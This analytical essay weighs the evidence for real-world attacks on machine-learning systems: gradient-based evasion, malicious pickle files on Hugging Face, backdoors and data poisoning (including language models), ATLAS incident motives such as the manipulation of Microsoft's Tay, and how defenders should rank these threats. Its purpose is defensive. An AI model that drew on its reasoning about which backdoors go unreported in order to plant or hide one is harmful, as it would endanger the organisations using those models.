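Attackers usually take the easiest way to get what they want, such as money or a stolen file. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about evasion attacks, which change an input to fool a model. Researchers often find these changes using gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the model's answer, but the paper found little sign that criminals use them.

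The team first searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that scammers had used for decades.

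An earlier contest, in which teams tried to fool a phishing detector with as few attempts as possible, had a similar result. The winners needed 320 attempts but were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 but submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on sophisticated algorithms. A criminal would probably prefer the faster method, even though researchers might rate it as less efficient.

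The phishing study examined pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may use gradients and say "we cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their finding to argue that gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, but it does not add a new search for attacks.

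Evasion also differs from a backdoor, so the finding applies only partly to backdoors. The economic reasoning still applies, because an attacker who can get a tampered model onto a victim's computer has an easier option than a backdoor.

Many models are distributed as pickle files, one of the formats that can carry malware. Security specialists have publicly warned of this danger since 2011. According to Kellas and colleagues, attackers have used pickle files on Hugging Face to steal passwords and take remote control of computers. In March 2025, 44.9 percent of the site's popular repositories still had pickle files, and people downloaded models from repositories containing them more than 2.1 billion times a month.

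| | Malicious code in a model file | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Add code to an existing file | Change the model without harming its normal accuracy |
| What the victim must do | Load the file | Put the model to use in a suitable task |
| What the attacker does next | Collect passwords or take control | Get the trigger to the model |
| Direct result | Access to the victim's computer | An answer that the attacker chose |

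If 1,000 people load a tampered model, malicious code in it could run on all 1,000 computers. If 20 of those people put the model into a product, and the attacker can send inputs to five of the products, a backdoor could work only in those five.

Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found that the rate of malicious models uploaded to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year. Part of that rise could reflect better scanning, but the payloads show that attackers do use uploaded models to spread malicious code. They don't show how much more common this is than backdoors. If victims detect malicious code half the time and backdoors 2 percent of the time, equal numbers of the two attacks would produce 25 reports of malicious code for every report of a backdoor.

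### How many systems an attacker can reach

Grosse and colleagues suggest in their 2023 survey that the small number of exposed systems may also help explain why so few incidents are known. An attacker who poisons data directly needs access to the training data to plant a backdoor and to the finished model's inputs to trigger it. Only 4.7 percent of the practitioners surveyed said that outsiders could reach both.

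Many backdoor experiments also gave the attacker a degree of control that few real attackers have. Of 32 backdoor papers that the survey used for comparison, 20 assumed that the attacker could change 10 to 30 percent of the training data. But real attackers' limited access to training data is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because later work found that about 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model.

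Attackers could reach many more practitioners through downloaded models. In the same survey, 48.1 percent of practitioners said they fine-tuned models they got from others, about ten times the share with exposed data and inputs. An attacker who backdoors a popular model doesn't need access to any victim's data, but the victim would still have to use the model in a way that exposes it to the trigger.

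For ordinary criminals, rarity seems the better explanation for the small number of reported incidents. The reasons backdoors would be rare include the easy profits from malicious code and the extra steps a backdoor needs, and these don't depend on how many incidents are reported. This could change if safer file formats become standard, because they would block malicious code but not backdoors in the weights. Criminals might then have a reason to use backdoors that they now lack.

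### Motives in the ATLAS record

Researchers' exercises in ATLAS already show that MITRE doesn't require a profit motive. The incidents show whether real attackers need one.

The attacks recorded in ATLAS had different motives. The fraud against a tax authority's facial recognition system was plainly about money. But in 2016 Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to produce racist messages, apparently for amusement or to embarrass Microsoft. Tay was poisoned without a trigger, and its inclusion may be one reason why ATLAS grades Training Data Poisoning as "realized".

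Two cases can disprove a rule, but they are too few to estimate a proportion. That would require sorting every ATLAS incident by motive, with a separate category for incidents whose record gives none. Without that category, someone sorting the incidents might assume that any unexplained attack was for profit, and the count would then assume the conclusion it was meant to test.

An earlier review shows how much the sorting rules matter. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) looked for malicious attacks carried out outside academic work, taking most of their examples from ATLAS. They found that many supposedly "real-world" cases didn't qualify. In one, researchers had bypassed the antivirus product Cylance and told the company. In another, academics had designed a printed patch to wear on a hat to avoid facial recognition.

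Raff and colleagues also left out attacks that people had carried out by hand, including the one on Tay. That made sense for a paper about automated attacks on models, but it removes the kind of simple attack that Apruzzese and colleagues say real attackers prefer. The remaining cases are therefore a poor guide to what attackers do.

Some motives don't fit neatly into a category. One person in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey described workers who sabotaged the labels on training data because they feared automation would replace them. Their motive was economic, but they weren't stealing anything.

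Profit could still make an attack more likely to reach the record. Stolen money leaves a gap in somebody's accounts, and the victim has a reason to investigate and call the police. A spy has every reason to avoid leaving such a trace. Suppose there are 20 attacks for profit and 20 for espionage, and victims disclose half of those they detect:

- Profit, detected half the time: 20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 5 reports
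- Espionage, detected 5 percent of the time: 20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5 reports

About 91 percent of the reports would then describe attacks made for profit, although only half of all attacks were. Even if MITRE accepted every report it received, its catalog would consist mostly of attacks made for profit.

The Tay case suggests that visibility matters more than profit. Nobody made money from it, but the chatbot's messages were public, so anyone could see that something had gone wrong. A profitable attack can go unnoticed if the thief takes small amounts that look like ordinary errors. If the backdoored check reader misread one check a month, the bank might write off the loss and never examine the model.

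### The case for putting observed attacks first

Defenders have limited time, so it makes sense for them to start with attacks they know are happening. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a sensible defender deals with the most likely threats first, just as a sensible attacker chooses the method that takes the fewest resources. An organization that still loads pickle files from untrusted sources should fix that before it hires someone to look for backdoor triggers.

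Observed attacks also show where practitioners misjudged the risks. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organizations in 2020 which attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoored models. None chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain, but one such attack, putting malicious files in public model repositories, later became one of the better-documented ways to attack people who use AI. A catalog based only on what practitioners feared in 2020 would have understated that risk.

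Preferring observed attacks would also keep a catalog shorter. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and defenses against them at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. If half of those papers had led to a new entry each, ATLAS would have nearly doubled from the 47 techniques and sub-techniques in its first edition. Only three of the 88 papers gave any cost in dollars, so readers would have had little help deciding which new entries deserved their time.

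Raff and colleagues put the argument in numerical terms. They measure risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. Suppose a bank estimates its yearly risks as follows:

- Malicious code in a model file: 5% × $200,000 = $10,000
- A backdoor in the check reader: 0.1% × $2,000,000 = $2,000

The bank should deal with malicious code first, even though a backdoor would cost ten times as much. But this order depends on knowing the probabilities. If the yearly chance of a backdoor could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent, the expected yearly loss runs from $200 to $20,000, and at the upper end the backdoor should come first.

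Raff and colleagues had the same problem. They put the probability of a poisoning attack at about zero, based on its difficulty and their own judgment. They looked for real examples and found few, which they attributed to that difficulty. The scarcity of examples adds little support for their estimate, because victims might not have noticed the attacks. But their practical advice doesn't depend on the estimate, since they recommend precautions that take few resources over resource-intensive efforts to make the model itself resistant.

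### Slow attacks by patient adversaries

An intelligence agency might plant a backdoor in one organization's model, wait two years and use it once. It doesn't need the attack to make money, and it would consider a public report a failure. A rule that prioritizes observed attacks would rank this kind last, however much damage it could do.

Investigators might also arrive too late to reconstruct what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. They are writing about AI agents, but a bank that discovered a two-year-old backdoor might likewise have already deleted the records of who supplied the training images and who changed them.

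Their suggestions for incident reports would also help with backdoors. They want reports on agents to include each component's version and source. If three companies reported seemingly unrelated failures and all had used the same version of a downloaded model, an investigator could see the connection. Each company on its own might have attributed its failure to chance.

But a state will also choose an easier method when one works, and stealing an employee's password is often easier than corrupting a model. A backdoor would be worth the extra effort mainly when the attacker needs something a password can't provide, such as access that remains after the victim changes every password and rebuilds its computers. None of the attacks described in the 2022 survey shows signs of state involvement, though a survey of practitioners is unlikely to uncover a state attack.

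Putting observed attacks first could also keep backdoors undetected. If a catalog leaves them out until someone finds one in use, fewer defenders will look for them. The resulting low count would then seem to justify leaving them out. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed a way around this before ATLAS existed. They asked researchers to register new kinds of attack in MITRE's framework as soon as they published them, so that security analysts could see them beside ordinary attacks. Defenders could still deal with observed attacks first.

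Pustozerova and colleagues take a similar position. They accept that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply chain attacks, and that sophisticated attacks on models are still uncommon. They still recommend preparing for these sophisticated attacks, because the damage could be severe and agents can now cause more of it.

Some precautions take little enough effort to make sense whether backdoors are hidden or rare. Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a digital signature to each training example and its label. If someone later changes either, the signature no longer matches. In the check reader example, this would expose all 300 altered images if the bank had signed the originals and the attacker could not sign the changed versions.

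Signatures would not catch an attacker who altered the data before the bank signed it. Raff and colleagues mention that such an attacker might take a job as a labeler, and they recommend having several people label the same example. The workers who sabotaged labels because they feared automation show that the danger is real, and that it can come from existing employees. Signed training data also would not protect a bank that downloads a finished model.
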